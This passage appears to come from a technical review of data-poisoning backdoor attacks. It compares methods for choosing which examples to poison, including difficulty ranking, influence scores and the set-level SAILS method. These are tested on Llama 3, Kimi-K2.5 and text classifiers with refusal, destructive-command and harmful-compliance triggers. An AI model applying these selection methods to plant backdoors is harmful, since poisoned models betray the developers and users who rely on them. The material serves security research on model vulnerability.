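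By the paper's own reasoning, selection should also matter most in the clean-label attack, but the researchers tested the theory in the dirty-label attack. There, the random examples are negative texts with false labels, so nearly all of them already have a large error. The factor $1/(1+e^z)$ is between 0.5 and 1 for any text that the classifier correctly classifies as negative, so choosing the most negative texts can at most double it. The factor varies far more among clean-label examples, from 0.5 for a review that the classifier scores as ambiguous to 0.02 for an enthusiastic one with $z=4$, a difference of almost 30 times. For 100 clean-label examples, the paper reports 55.6% with selection and gives no figure for random choice.

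## Why examples that a model finds difficult make stronger poison

Other researchers have since compared selected examples with random ones in clean-label attacks. Most of them choose the examples that a model finds hardest and ignore how often the trigger appears.

The case for this rule rests on four claims, only some of which have good evidence. First, a model learns little from an example it already gets right, because training adjusts the weights in proportion to the error. Second, when a text's ordinary content doesn't explain its label, the trigger becomes the easiest feature for the model to rely on. Third, a proxy model can identify such texts, because it gives their labels a low probability. Fourth, texts that are difficult for the proxy tend to be difficult for other models too, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim model.

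### How much easy examples contribute

The earliest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, the classifier never forgot roughly 66% of the poisoned images. The researchers then removed poisoned images, starting with those the classifier had never forgotten. The attack success rate (ASR) barely changed until 40% were gone, whereas removing images at random lowered it from the start. Many easy examples are therefore redundant. They still have some value, though, because the ASR fell between 40% and 60%, when the researchers were still removing only never-forgotten images.

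Wu, Han and colleagues, in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), replaced forgetting with a score derived from the gradient. For a network with weights $\theta$, the gradient of the loss on a poisoned example is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{k}(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_\theta f_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, $y_k$ is 1 for the attacker's target class and 0 for every other class, and $f_k$ is the network's raw output for class $k$. The difference in brackets is the error, as in the word-counting classifier. The score is the length of the vector of errors, $\lVert p-y\rVert_2$. With two classes, an example scores 0.14 if the network gives the target class a probability of 0.9, and 1.27 if it gives 0.1. The score only approximates how far an example moves the weights, because it leaves out the other factor, $\nabla_\theta f_k$, which can differ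 between two examples with the same error.

The score also depends on when the attacker measures it. Wu and colleagues scored examples with a network that had trained briefly on poisoned images. When they trained it for longer, the examples it selected made weaker poison than random ones, probably because the network had already fitted the most influential examples and no longer made errors on them. The method of You and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring examples with a model that has never seen the trigger.

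### When the content does not explain the label

In *Wicked Oddities*, Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a clean-label attacker could get some of the advantage of false labels by choosing unusual members of the target class, whose ordinary features predict the label poorly.

Their attacker supplies the images for one class and never sees the others, like a contributor who photographs one region's plants for a larger collection. Such an attacker can't train a classifier to tell the classes apart. Instead, a publicly available image model converts each image into a list of numbers, $z$, that describes its features. The difficulty score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar images in the same class:

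$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)$$

An image that looks like many others scores near 0, and an odd one scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues then poisoned easy, random or hard images with the same trigger. They used two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200, and two triggers, a pattern optimised in advance and a plain wave pattern:

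| Dataset and trigger | ASR with easy images | ASR with random images | ASR with hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, optimised pattern | 13.1% | 56.2% | 89.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, optimised pattern | 1.9% | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, wave pattern | 2.9% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

This is the most direct evidence that difficulty matters, because the ASR rises with difficulty in every row. In the second row, choosing hard images raises the ASR only 5 points above random choice, while choosing easy images lowers it by 88 points. A random draw usually contains some hard examples, and sometimes those are enough for the attack to succeed.

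The rule was less reliable on a dataset of traffic signs. With a small checkerboard as the trigger, selection raised the ASR only from 5.8% to 10.9%. Nguyen and colleagues also measured difficulty with a classifier trained to separate the target class from unrelated photographs. In several traffic-sign tests, examples selected this way did worse than random ones. A proxy trained with little information about the victim's task can evidently rate examples as difficult because of oddities irrelevant to that task.

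### Ranking texts by a clean model's confidence

You et al. applied the idea to text. They trained a classifier on clean data and used it to score every candidate with the trigger already inserted. They then ranked the candidates by the probability the classifier gave to the target label, from lowest to highest, so the texts it got wrong came first, followed by those it only just got right.

They compared attacks with and without this ranking on four datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), abusive tweets (HSOL), machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). The victim was RoBERTa, and they averaged each result over three random seeds. The paper plots the comparison and describes the improvement as "clear and consistent" for all the attacks. For SST-2 at a poison rate of 1%, it also gives numbers:

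| Trigger | ASR without selection | ASR with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 19.2% | 86.1% |
| Inserted letter string | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| Biblical style, from an older rewriting model | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Biblical style, from GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% |

The two columns come from different tables in the paper. The first table isn't labeled as leaving out selection, but its numbers differ from those reported for the same attacks with selection.

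The gain from selection ranges from 2 to 67 points. The Biblical style from GPT-3.5 worked so well with random examples that selection could improve it only slightly. The inserted letter string failed with both random and selected examples, so selection can't make a trigger work if the model hardly learns it. Across all four datasets, selection never lowered accuracy on ordinary text by more than 0.8 points.

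The results on abusive tweets fit the claim about competing explanations. Without selection, inserted triggers did poorly on these tweets. You et al. attribute this to obvious profanities, which make the tweets so easy to classify that a trigger hardly matters. With selection, the inserted sentence reached 99.3%.

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, compared random selection with three rules for choosing which examples to poison. Their attacker can read the whole training set and trains a proxy model on it, by default BERT. Suppose that BERT gives four favourable reviews probabilities of 0.03, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.97 of being positive. Minimum selects the review at 0.03, which BERT confidently misclassifies. Below50 selects the one at 0.46, which BERT narrowly gets wrong, and Above50 selects the one at 0.54,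 which BERT narrowly gets right. None of the rules selects the review at 0.97, which BERT confidently gets right.

Kirci and Gursoy tried each rule with four triggers (an inserted sentence, inserted letter strings, a Biblical style and a sentence structure), three datasets and four victim models, at a poison rate of 2%. Across the 48 combinations, ASR averaged 42.2% with random choice, 67.7% with Minimum, 55.2% with Above50 and 53.1% with Below50. Minimum beat random choice in 37 of the 48.

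Minimum did little harm to accuracy on ordinary text, lowering it by at most 2 points on the two film-review datasets and usually by less than 1. Above50's effect was more erratic. With RoBERTa as the victim model and IMDB as the dataset, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points for two of the triggers, and for a third it dropped to 50%, no better than guessing.

The average gain of 25.5 points is probably too high. In six combinations, random choice had an ASR of exactly 0, and the victim's accuracy on ordinary text was exactly 86.0% on hate speech or 49.9% on SST-2. A model that gave every text the same label would produce figures like these, so training had probably failed, and any other result would look like an improvement. Training also seems to have failed with Minimum in a seventh combination. Without these seven, the gain is about 21 points. Two of the random-choice success rates for hate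 speech are also identical to the corresponding SST-2 figures, which looks like a copying error. Kirci and Gursoy give only one figure per combination and don't report variation between runs, so small differences in their tables mean little. But a gain of around 20 points over so many combinations is unlikely to be luck.

### Mislabelled, borderline and extreme examples

A text can be difficult because its label is wrong. Wan and colleagues removed such texts by hand, but Kirci and Gursoy treat the labels in their datasets as correct and don't report checking the texts they selected. Minimum is especially likely to select labelling errors, because it takes the texts that BERT rates as least likely to be positive even after training on them with the label "positive".

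You and colleagues had five student annotators check labels. The annotators agreed with the intended label for 98 of 100 texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in a Biblical style, but for only 78 of 100 from the older rewriting model. The researchers report no separate check of the top-ranked texts, where errors would collect. A 1% attack on SST-2 needs 69 poisoned examples, chosen from a pool with one rewritten version of each of the 6,920 training texts. If 2% of those versions had doubtful labels, that would be about 138 texts, twice the number the attack needs.

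Mislabelled texts don't make the attack less effective, but they make "clean-label" a less accurate description of it. A careful reader could spot them, and a developer who relabelled the data would remove much of their effect. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from the attack being partly dirty-label.

Above50 provides a rough test of this explanation, because it excludes every text that the proxy misclassifies and so probably most of the mislabelled ones. These are the average ASRs for each dataset, over the four triggers and four victim models:

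| Dataset | Random | Minimum | Above50 | Below50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 38% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| SST-2 (single sentences) | 48% | 66% | 66% | 43% |
| Hate speech | 41% | 60% | 39% | 42% |

Above50 did much better than random choice on both film-review datasets, and it matched Minimum on SST-2. Difficulty therefore seems to help even when the labels are right. On hate speech, though, Above50 did no better than random choice, and the whole gain came from texts that BERT confidently misclassified.

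Kirci and Gursoy conclude that the benefit comes mainly from such confidently misclassified texts. That fits the hate-speech results but not the SST-2 results. Texts on either side of the 50% line also had very different effects, although they were about equally hard for the proxy. Below50 did better than Above50 on IMDB but much worse on SST-2, where it also did worse than random selection.

One possible reason is that Below50 had too few texts to choose from. Poisoning 2% of a dataset that is half positive takes about 4% of the positive texts, and BERT may have misclassified fewer than that in its own training data. Below50 would then have produced a smaller poison set than the other rules. The paper doesn't report how many texts were available, so it is unclear whether borderline misclassified texts are weak poison or there were too few of them.

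### From one model to another

Because the attacker usually can't question the victim model, the rule is useful only if difficulty carries over from the proxy. Kirci and Gursoy tested this by changing the proxy. The table gives the ASR on IMDB for the inserted sentence, with examples chosen by Minimum, except in the first row:

| Proxy that chose the examples | LSTM victim | BERT victim | RoBERTa victim |
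|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 13.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| LSTM | 15.7% | 44.0% | 5.0% |
| BERT | 16.0% | 62.0% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa | 19.3% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| DistilBERT | 21.3% | 72.3% | 91.0% |

BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) are pretrained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The LSTM is an older type of network that Kirci and Gursoy trained from scratch. Examples chosen using any of the transformers worked well against both transformer victims, BERT and RoBERTa. Those chosen using RoBERTa even worked better against BERT than those chosen using BERT itself. Examples chosen using the LSTM helped against BERT but were useless against RoBERTa.

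Selecting examples also did little to strengthen attacks on the LSTM, whichever proxy was used to choose them. Over all twelve combinations of trigger and dataset, Minimum raised the average ASR from 58% to 61% for the LSTM and from 42% to 72% for BERT. The LSTM was more vulnerable than BERT to random poison, so selection had less room to raise its ASR, but that can't explain the low figures in the table.

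In the image experiments, selected examples also transferred between models, though not always. Nguyen and colleagues chose images with one type of network and poisoned a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. With the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 11.3% to 47.2%. On traffic signs, with a related transformer as the victim, it rose only from 6.7% to 7.5%. With a faint overlaid picture as the trigger instead, the ASR on the same signs rose from 26.9% to 54.7%. Transfer therefore depends on the trigger as well as on the two models.

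Proxies can disagree about which examples are difficult. For one CIFAR-10 class, Nguyen and colleagues compared their distance score with a score from a classifier trained on the whole dataset. The correlation was 0.50, so each score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. But the two approaches can produce equally strong poison. When they selected images by the loss of a classifier that had seen all the classes, a method from 2023, the wave pattern reached an ASR of 80.8%, compared with 80.6% for their own score. A proxy can apparently rank many examples differently from the victim and still find enough useful ones.

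### Where the advantage shrinks

Selection improves the attack much less when the attacker can mislabel examples. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, selection raised the attack success rate by only 2 to 5 points in dirty-label tests on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues scored images with networks trained under seven different settings and found gains of 3 to 10 points over random choice on the same dataset.

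The likely reason, which also applies to Wan and colleagues' ablation, is that nearly every dirty-label example already has a large error. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, reports much larger gradients for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training. Its explanation is that the poisoned images come from different classes but all carry the same target label.

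However, percentage points understate the benefit in these image experiments, because random poison already succeeded about nine times in ten. The reduction in poisoned examples is more informative. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, selection on CIFAR-10 reached the same ASR with 25% to 53% fewer poisoned images. The comparison also favored random choice, because it used the best of 30 random runs but the best of only three selection runs, which took about the same total computing time. Needing fewer examples would help an attacker who can add only a few, even if the ASR rose by only a few points.

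The rule is much less certain to work for models that write text. RoBERTa and BERT are small by current standards, and in these experiments they choose between a few labels, so the proxy's probability of the right label is a natural measure of difficulty. A generative model has no short list of answers. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to refuse harmless requests whenever a trigger appears. A clean model assigns almost no probability to a refusal for any of those requests, so nearly all the candidates are difficult, much as in a dirty-label attack. By the reasoning above, confidence should be a poor guide to which ones to choose.

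The little evidence on generative models is indirect. Muhamed and colleagues looked at which instructions appeared in their most effective poison sets, but they did not test selecting instructions by a proxy's confidence. The instructions tended to be open-ended, such as requests to describe or summarise something, with a short input and a long expected answer. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the target response can plausibly replace the whole answer in this format. If so, these instructions work partly because the target response fits them, whereas the best poison in the classifier experiments was text that fitted its label badly. The best instructions also depended on the target. Descriptive tasks worked well for teaching a model to refuse, and short factual questions worked well for teaching it to output a system command. An instruction's general difficulty therefore doesn't determine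 its value as poison.

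## Choosing a whole set instead of the best single examples

The value of a poisoned example also depends on the other examples in the poison set. Most of the selection rules described so far use pointwise scoring, which finds the strongest set only if the examples don't change one another's effect. Muhamed and colleagues tested this assumption.

The main experiments fine-tune Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and plant three backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, a fixed phrase should make the model refuse a harmless request, answer with a destructive system command, or agree to a harmful request it would normally refuse. The small version of each test mixes two to five poisoned examples with 100 or 200 clean ones, and the large version mixes five or nine with about 1,000. The attacker picks from a pool of 800 or 900 instructions.

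These tests produced the range in attack success rate (ASR) mentioned earlier, from 3% to 80% depending only on the choice of examples. If anything, that range understates the spread, because in the small refusal test most random sets had an ASR of 0%, while the best set that the researchers' method found reached 78%.

However, the researchers chose conditions in which selection could make a difference. For each test, they used the smallest number of poison examples that gave a noticeable ASR. When they varied this number in the large versions, the attack failed with four or fewer examples, and success rose steeply above that. The range therefore applies to an attacker with barely enough poison examples. With many more, random sets would probably do well too, and the range would narrow.

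### Redundant and complementary examples

A trial run measures the strength of a whole poison set $S$. Mathematically, that strength splits into contributions from single examples, from pairs, and from larger groups:

$$R(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}b_{ij}+\cdots$$

Here $c$ is the result without any poison, $a_i$ is what example $i$ adds alone, and $b_{ij}$ is what examples $i$ and $j$ add together beyond their separate effects. If every $b_{ij}$ and every later term is zero, strength is additive, and the examples with the highest $a_i$ make the best set. Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative and complementary if it is positive. Suppose one example alone raises ASR by 10 points and another raises it by 15. If their effects were additive, the pair would raise it by 25 points. If the pair raises it by only 16, the examples are largely redundant, and if the pair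 raises it by 40, they are complementary.

Pointwise scoring can therefore fail in two ways. The score may be a poor estimate of $a_i$, which Muhamed and colleagues call precision loss. Even if the scores are right, their sum may be wrong because it omits pair terms that matter, which they call additivity loss. A better score can reduce precision loss but not additivity loss.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, work out the pair term for logistic regression, the kind of classifier behind the word-counting example. Up to a constant, it is

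$$\kappa(a,b)=(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle$$

The first two factors are the classifier's errors on the two examples, and the last is a weighted measure of how much their features overlap. A positive $\kappa$ means the examples are redundant. If two similar texts have the same label, their errors have the same sign, so the second text adds little to the first. If their labels differ, the signs differ, and the classifier learns more from the pair than it would from the two texts separately. All the poisoned examples in a backdoor attack usually share one target, so similar ones should be redundant.

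### Four examples that teach a model to refuse

These effects were large in the refusal test. Muhamed and colleagues built a set of four examples greedily from 900 candidates. At each step, they ran a trial with each remaining candidate added to the set and kept the one that gave the best result. This took about 3,600 trial runs. ASR was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

This jump alone doesn't prove that the examples interact. ASR would also stay at zero and then rise sharply if each example pushed the model a fixed distance towards refusing, and refusals appeared only once the total passed a threshold. But in that case, the four strongest single examples would make the strongest set of four different examples, and four copies of the best one would do better still.

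The greedy set of four examples reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76%, compared with 49% for the four best single examples and 0% for four copies of the best one. Errors in the single-example scores can't explain the gap, because the researchers measured each example's effect with a real trial run, using a training procedure that gives the same result every time. They ranked the examples by triggered loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the target response after the trigger. Triggered loss can separate examples that all have an ASR of zero.

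The copies probably failed because the model learned to refuse one particular request instead of every request containing the trigger. The instructions in the greedy set came from unrelated subjects, including astronomy and literature, which fits this explanation.

### Influence scores

The pointwise methods in these experiments mostly use influence scores. An influence score estimates how much one training example would change some measure of the model's behaviour, without retraining the model. For a backdoor, the measure is the triggered loss, and the classical score is

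$$s_i=g_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_i$$

The gradient $g_i$ describes how training on example $i$ would change the weights, and $g_{\text{target}}$ describes which change to the weights would make the target response more likely. The matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss, because the same step has a larger effect in some directions than in others. An example gets a high score if the two changes point in similar directions. TRAK, the method that appears most often in the comparisons, approximates this calculation with compressed gradients.

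A group's influence is defined as the sum of its members' scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether this sum is useful. They removed groups of training examples and retrained simple classifiers without them, using 1,700 groups per dataset that were deliberately made up of similar or influential examples. The predicted effects were often far too small, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues called this surprising and constructed counterexamples to show that it need not hold in general.

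*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a simpler counterexample, in which the two data points with the largest individual effects have a smaller effect as a pair than one of them has alone, even though every individual effect is known exactly. The two findings are compatible because ranking a varied collection of groups, some a hundred times larger than others, is much easier than finding the single strongest group of a given size.

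For large language models, the scores for single examples are themselves unreliable. Muhamed and colleagues compared TRAK's ranking of single examples with the ranking from real trial runs. The correlation was 0.52 in the refusal test, 0.23 in the command test and −0.17 in the compliance test, where the examples TRAK ranked highest were among the weakest candidates. TRAK's top-ranked example was not the true best in any of the three tests. Both kinds of error were therefore present, and the experiments don't show how much of the shortfall each caused.

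Using the victim's own gradients gave no clear advantage either. The researchers computed TRAK scores on ten models and used each model's selection to poison all ten. In all three tests, the selection made with a victim's own gradients was never the best one for that victim. This suggests that the scores were poor at identifying effective examples for any of the models. The researchers take it as confirmation that influence is specific to a model, but that seems wrong, because scores tailored to a model should then work best on that model.

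### The same problem in harmless data

Developers who want a small, good training set face the same choice as the attacker, and their experiments provide independent evidence. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 50,000 that covered eight domains, such as mathematics, code and dialogue. Examples from different domains tended to complement each other, while those from the same domain tended to be redundant. In about 100 measured groups of three, single and pair effects together accounted for 90% of the variation. Adding the pair effects cut the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.004.

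Their results also separate the two kinds of error, and here adding up single scores did more harm than using poor scores. On their measure of improvement over the base model, random choice scored 0.549 and LESS, a gradient-based pointwise method, scored 0.548. Taking the top examples by near-ideal single scores gave 0.603, and first deciding how many examples to take from each domain raised this to 0.694.

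*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives LESS more credit, citing it as matching the performance of a full dataset with 5% of the data, but criticises it for ignoring interactions. The two accounts can both be right, because in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues the full dataset also scored 0.548, so both LESS and a thousand random examples matched it.

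Heo and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, because they added a term for pairs of examples to an influence score and changed nothing else. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and averaged its results over seven tasks. The average score was 57.3 with plain influence scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the pair term. About two thirds of the gap between plain influence scores and random selection came from one mathematics test, so the average overstates how general the failure was.

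These studies select thousands of examples to teach broad competence, whereas a backdoor attack may use two examples to teach a single response. They support the idea that examples interact, but they don't show how strongly poisoned examples interact.

### Predicting the strength of a set

If scores for single examples can't be trusted, the alternative is to judge whole sets, but there are too many to try. A pool of 900 candidates contains about 27 billion sets of four. A small test run took three minutes on one GPU (the type of chip used to train models). At that rate, trying every set would take about 155,000 years.

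Muhamed and colleagues propose SAILS (Set-level Audit-Informed Iterative Learned Selection), which replaces most of these trials with predictions. A small text model, the predictor, learns from several hundred trial runs to predict a set's strength from the text of its examples. It then ranks a very large number of new sets, and the attacker tests the few highest-ranked ones in further trial runs. The attacker uses the results to train the predictor further, and keeps the strongest set measured at any point. SAILS is black-box because the predictor never uses the victim's weights or gradients, but it needs a great deal of feedback.

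The checks matter because a high predicted score is often wrong. Each prediction combines a set's real strength with some error, and the more sets there are, the more likely the top scores are to include a large error in the set's favour. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The researchers demonstrated this on SmolLM-360M, a model small enough for a trial run to take about a minute. They enlarged the candidate pool from 900 to 50,000 examples and used TRAK to choose pairs from it. The larger pool included all the original candidates, so its best pair could not be weaker. TRAK's scores rose, but ASR fell from 36% to 16%. Each of these ASRs is for the best of TRAK's ten highest-ranked pairs, so testing ten pairs did not make up for a poor ranking. With SAILS, ASR rose from 60% to 68% when the pool was enlarged.

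A learned predictor can fail in the same way. When the researchers searched too aggressively for sets that it rated highly, the predicted strength kept improving while the real ASR could drop to single digits. Part of the reason is that strong sets are rare. If the predictor learns from 500 random sets and the attacker then checks the top 10 out of 500,000, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the original 500 was as extreme as those ten. Its ratings are therefore guesses for the sets that matter most, and training it on the results of the checks corrects some of them.

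The paper includes a theorem about what the checks can guarantee. Let $S_{\text{best}}$ be the strongest set that the predictor ranked, $S_{\text{out}}$ the strongest of those checked, $\mathcal{A}$ the collection of checked sets and $\hat R$ the predicted strength. Then

$$R(S_{\text{best}})-R(S_{\text{out}})\le\big[R(S_{\text{best}})-\hat R(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ +\min_{S\in\mathcal{A}}\big[\hat R(S)-R(S)\big]_+$$

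where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative number with zero. The loss is small if the predictor doesn't badly underrate the best set and if at least one checked set lives up to its prediction. Other checked sets can be wildly overrated without doing harm, because the trial run exposes them. The theorem assumes exact measurements and covers only the sets the predictor ranked, so it gives no assurance about stronger sets that the search never proposed.

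### How much SAILS adds

The abstract reports a 30-point average advantage over the strongest influence methods. That comparison gives SAILS 1,500 trial runs and the influence methods 10. The following table shows ASR in the small tests, with the equal comparison in the last three rows:

| Selection method | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
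| Best influence method for each test | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| One influence method, best of its top-ranked sets | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

With equal numbers of trial runs, the advantage is 21 points. This is probably a little too high, because Muhamed and colleagues report the strongest version of SAILS for each test, and the versions search differently. In a separate comparison of two search strategies, using either one throughout would have given an average between 72% and 73%, reducing the advantage to about 17 points.

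An attacker who tried 1,500 random sets and kept the best (fourth row) would have done as well, on average, as one who ranked sets with an influence method, which requires the victim's gradients. More than half of the improvement from 24% to 77% came from measuring many sets, without any learned predictor.

With very few trials, TRAK does better than SAILS. On SmolLM, TRAK reached 36% after ten trial runs, before SAILS would have had enough data to learn from. The best random pairs levelled off at about 45%, and TRAK reached 54% when it also had 1,500 runs. SAILS reached 68%, after roughly 370 runs according to the main text and 1,068 according to an appendix.

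Penalizing similar examples also closes part of the gap between TRAK and SAILS. In the large refusal test, TRAK alone stayed between 3% and 6%, but the best combination of TRAK and a penalty reached 76%, against 80% for SAILS. This suggests that redundancy was TRAK's main problem in this test. The penalty helped less in the command test, where SAILS led by 69% to 49%.

The large tests also show whether small trial runs, which take about three minutes, can stand in for large ones, which take about 40. The researchers trained the predictor only on small runs, used it to rank sets for the large tests, and made the final choice with about ten large runs. This gave an average ASR of 69%, compared with 52% for random search with the same total computing time, enough for 120 large runs. In the compliance test, though, SAILS reached 58%, only two points above the best TRAK-based search.

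SAILS's advantage varied outside these three tests. When a four-billion-parameter model learned to translate requests into shell commands, SAILS reached 67%, against 47% for the best of 1,200 random sets. For the shopping agent that bought particular sneakers, SAILS reached 91%, against 84% for the best of 750 random pairs.

### A fine-tuning service and nine unfamiliar models

The experiment closest to a real black-box attack used Kimi-K2.5 through a commercial fine-tuning service. The service hid the model's weights and gradients, so no influence method could run on it. The training set had two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. With a random pair of poisoned examples, the model refused an average of 16% of harmless requests containing the trigger. It refused 46% with the best of 200 random pairs and 72% with the pair SAILS chose.

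That figure is the best result on the held-out inputs among ten final pairs that SAILS proposed after its 200 trial runs. Choosing the best pair on the same inputs used to report its score tends to inflate the score slightly. Results also varied by about 7 points either way between random seeds. Neither problem is large enough to explain the 26-point lead over the best random pair.

This attacker could still run trials on the victim's own base model. To test the attack without that access, Muhamed and colleagues poisoned nine other models, five Llama models and four from different families, with ten sets that SAILS had selected for Llama 3 8B and ten random sets, all unchanged.

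They compared the best of the ten SAILS sets with the best of the ten random sets on each model, using triggered loss rather than ASR. The SAILS sets won 16 of the 27 comparisons, with six of nine models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance. If the two methods were equally good, each would win about half. Many margins were tiny, such as a loss of 0.590 against 0.591 in one of the refusal wins. But for the command backdoor on Mistral 7B, the best random set had a loss of 0.006, while the best SAILS set had a loss of 0.438.

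The comparison also picks the best of the ten sets separately for each model, which this attacker couldn't do, because finding the best set would require trial runs on that model. An attacker who must commit to one set in advance has less to gain. For refusal and compliance, many of the SAILS sets beat the random average across the nine models, so some of what makes a set effective seems to carry over. But there is little evidence that the attack would be strong on an unknown model.

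### Trials that resemble the victim's training

In most of these experiments, the attacker runs trials with the same base model, clean data and training procedure as the victim. Real attackers usually can't count on that, so the results under altered training conditions matter for judging how realistic the threat is.

The main tests use full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. This makes each trial repeatable, but developers normally train on small random batches, so the outcome depends on the order of the batches. The researchers retrained the selected sets with small batches and five random seeds each. SAILS kept a higher average ASR than the best influence method in all three tests, although the results differed substantially between seeds. A set that worked well in the attacker's trial could therefore do worse in the victim's run.

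Doubling the clean data had a larger effect. With full-batch training, ASR fell to 0% in every test, for both SAILS and the influence methods. With small batches, the attack partly survived, and the SAILS sets reached up to 71% ASR on individual seeds. The sets had been just strong enough to work under the conditions the attacker tested, and an extra 100 or 200 clean examples could make them fail. An average over seeds would hide this unpredictability, since the same poisoned dataset might produce a working backdoor in one training run and little or nothing in the next.

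The doubling experiment suggests that the clean data matters. Giving the predictor information about the clean data hardly improved its predictions, which seems to show that the clean data matters little, but this is weaker evidence. If the clean data was the same in every trial of a test, as the set-up implies, that information couldn't have helped to tell one poison set from another.

Cost is a weaker objection. In a small test, 1,500 trial runs, the predictor's training and the final checks took about 76 hours on one GPU, which Muhamed and colleagues price at $75 to $150. The same number of large runs would take about 1,000 hours, so it matters that the predictor can be trained on small ones. The Kimi experiment needed roughly 210 runs of ten minutes each. A determined individual could afford these sums. The researchers expect that attacking models with 70 billion parameters or more would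 require cheaper trials, but the Kimi experiment shows that an attack on a large model can still be feasible when a company sells fine-tuning as a service.

Selecting a set this way would be harder for pretraining, because each trial run would mean pretraining a model and the candidate pool could be the whole web. Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining or preference training, or try their selected sets against active defences, so their results apply only to fine-tuning by developers who take no special precautions.

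### What random tests miss

Within those limits, the experiments are strong evidence that random poison sets understate the worst case. The shopping agent shows this most clearly, because Muhamed and colleagues report the distribution of ASR across 750 random pairs. The median was 0% and the mean was 8.5%, but 10% of pairs reached at least 27%, 5% reached at least 66%, and the best reached 84%.

A developer who averaged the results from a few random pairs would probably conclude that two poisoned examples are nearly harmless. Even testing more pairs and taking the worst result is unreliable. If one pair in twenty is dangerous, the chance that ten random draws include no dangerous pair is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. It takes 59 draws to reduce that chance below 5%.

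How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who posts poisoned text and never sees a result is in effect drawing at random or relying on a proxy's scores, so the average is a reasonable forecast. But the average is badly misleading if the attacker can run trials on the same base model. Muhamed and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's vulnerability means little unless researchers state how hard the attacker searched. This is a fair demand, and researchers could meet it with little extra work by reporting the best set they found and the number of trials alongside the average.

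The best set found gives only a lower bound on how strong the attack can be. On SmolLM, a search that took far more compute reached an attack success rate of 74%, 6 percentage points above SAILS. That search used about 6,500 trial runs to train a language model to write poison sets. It is not known how much stronger the strongest possible pair would be.

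## Selecting preference pairs by another model's scores

Muhamed and colleagues did not test preference training, but other researchers have been selecting poisoned examples for it since 2023. The early attacks swapped the labels on existing comparisons. A method published in 2026 leaves every text and label unchanged and alters the model only by choosing which comparisons to keep.

### What a pair of answers teaches

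A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt $p$, a preferred or "chosen" response $r^+$, and a rejected response $r^-$. In classic RLHF, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss on one pair is

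$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\Pr_M[r^+\mid p]}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}[r^+\mid p]}-\log\frac{\Pr_M[r^-\mid p]}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}[r^-\mid p]}\right]\right)$$

Here $M$ is the model in training and "ref" is a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls when $M$ favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the copy does. The constant $\beta$ controls the strength of regularisation, so a large $\beta$ keeps $M$ close to its starting point.

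The better of two answers to a prompt may also be longer, warmer or more formal, and training reinforces whatever differences separate the two. Many of these differences cancel out over a whole dataset. For example, if the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, length doesn't predict which answer is chosen. If someone discards the pairs where the chosen answer is shorter, a model trained on the rest will learn to write longer answers, even though every remaining pair is genuine and correctly labeled.

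### Scoring pairs with an instruction

Length is easy to count, but a fondness for owls is not. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) use a language model to do the measuring. Their method, logit-linear selection (LLS), starts from a description of the target behaviour in a system prompt, an instruction that a language model receives before the user's request. A scoring model $M$ then rates each pair:

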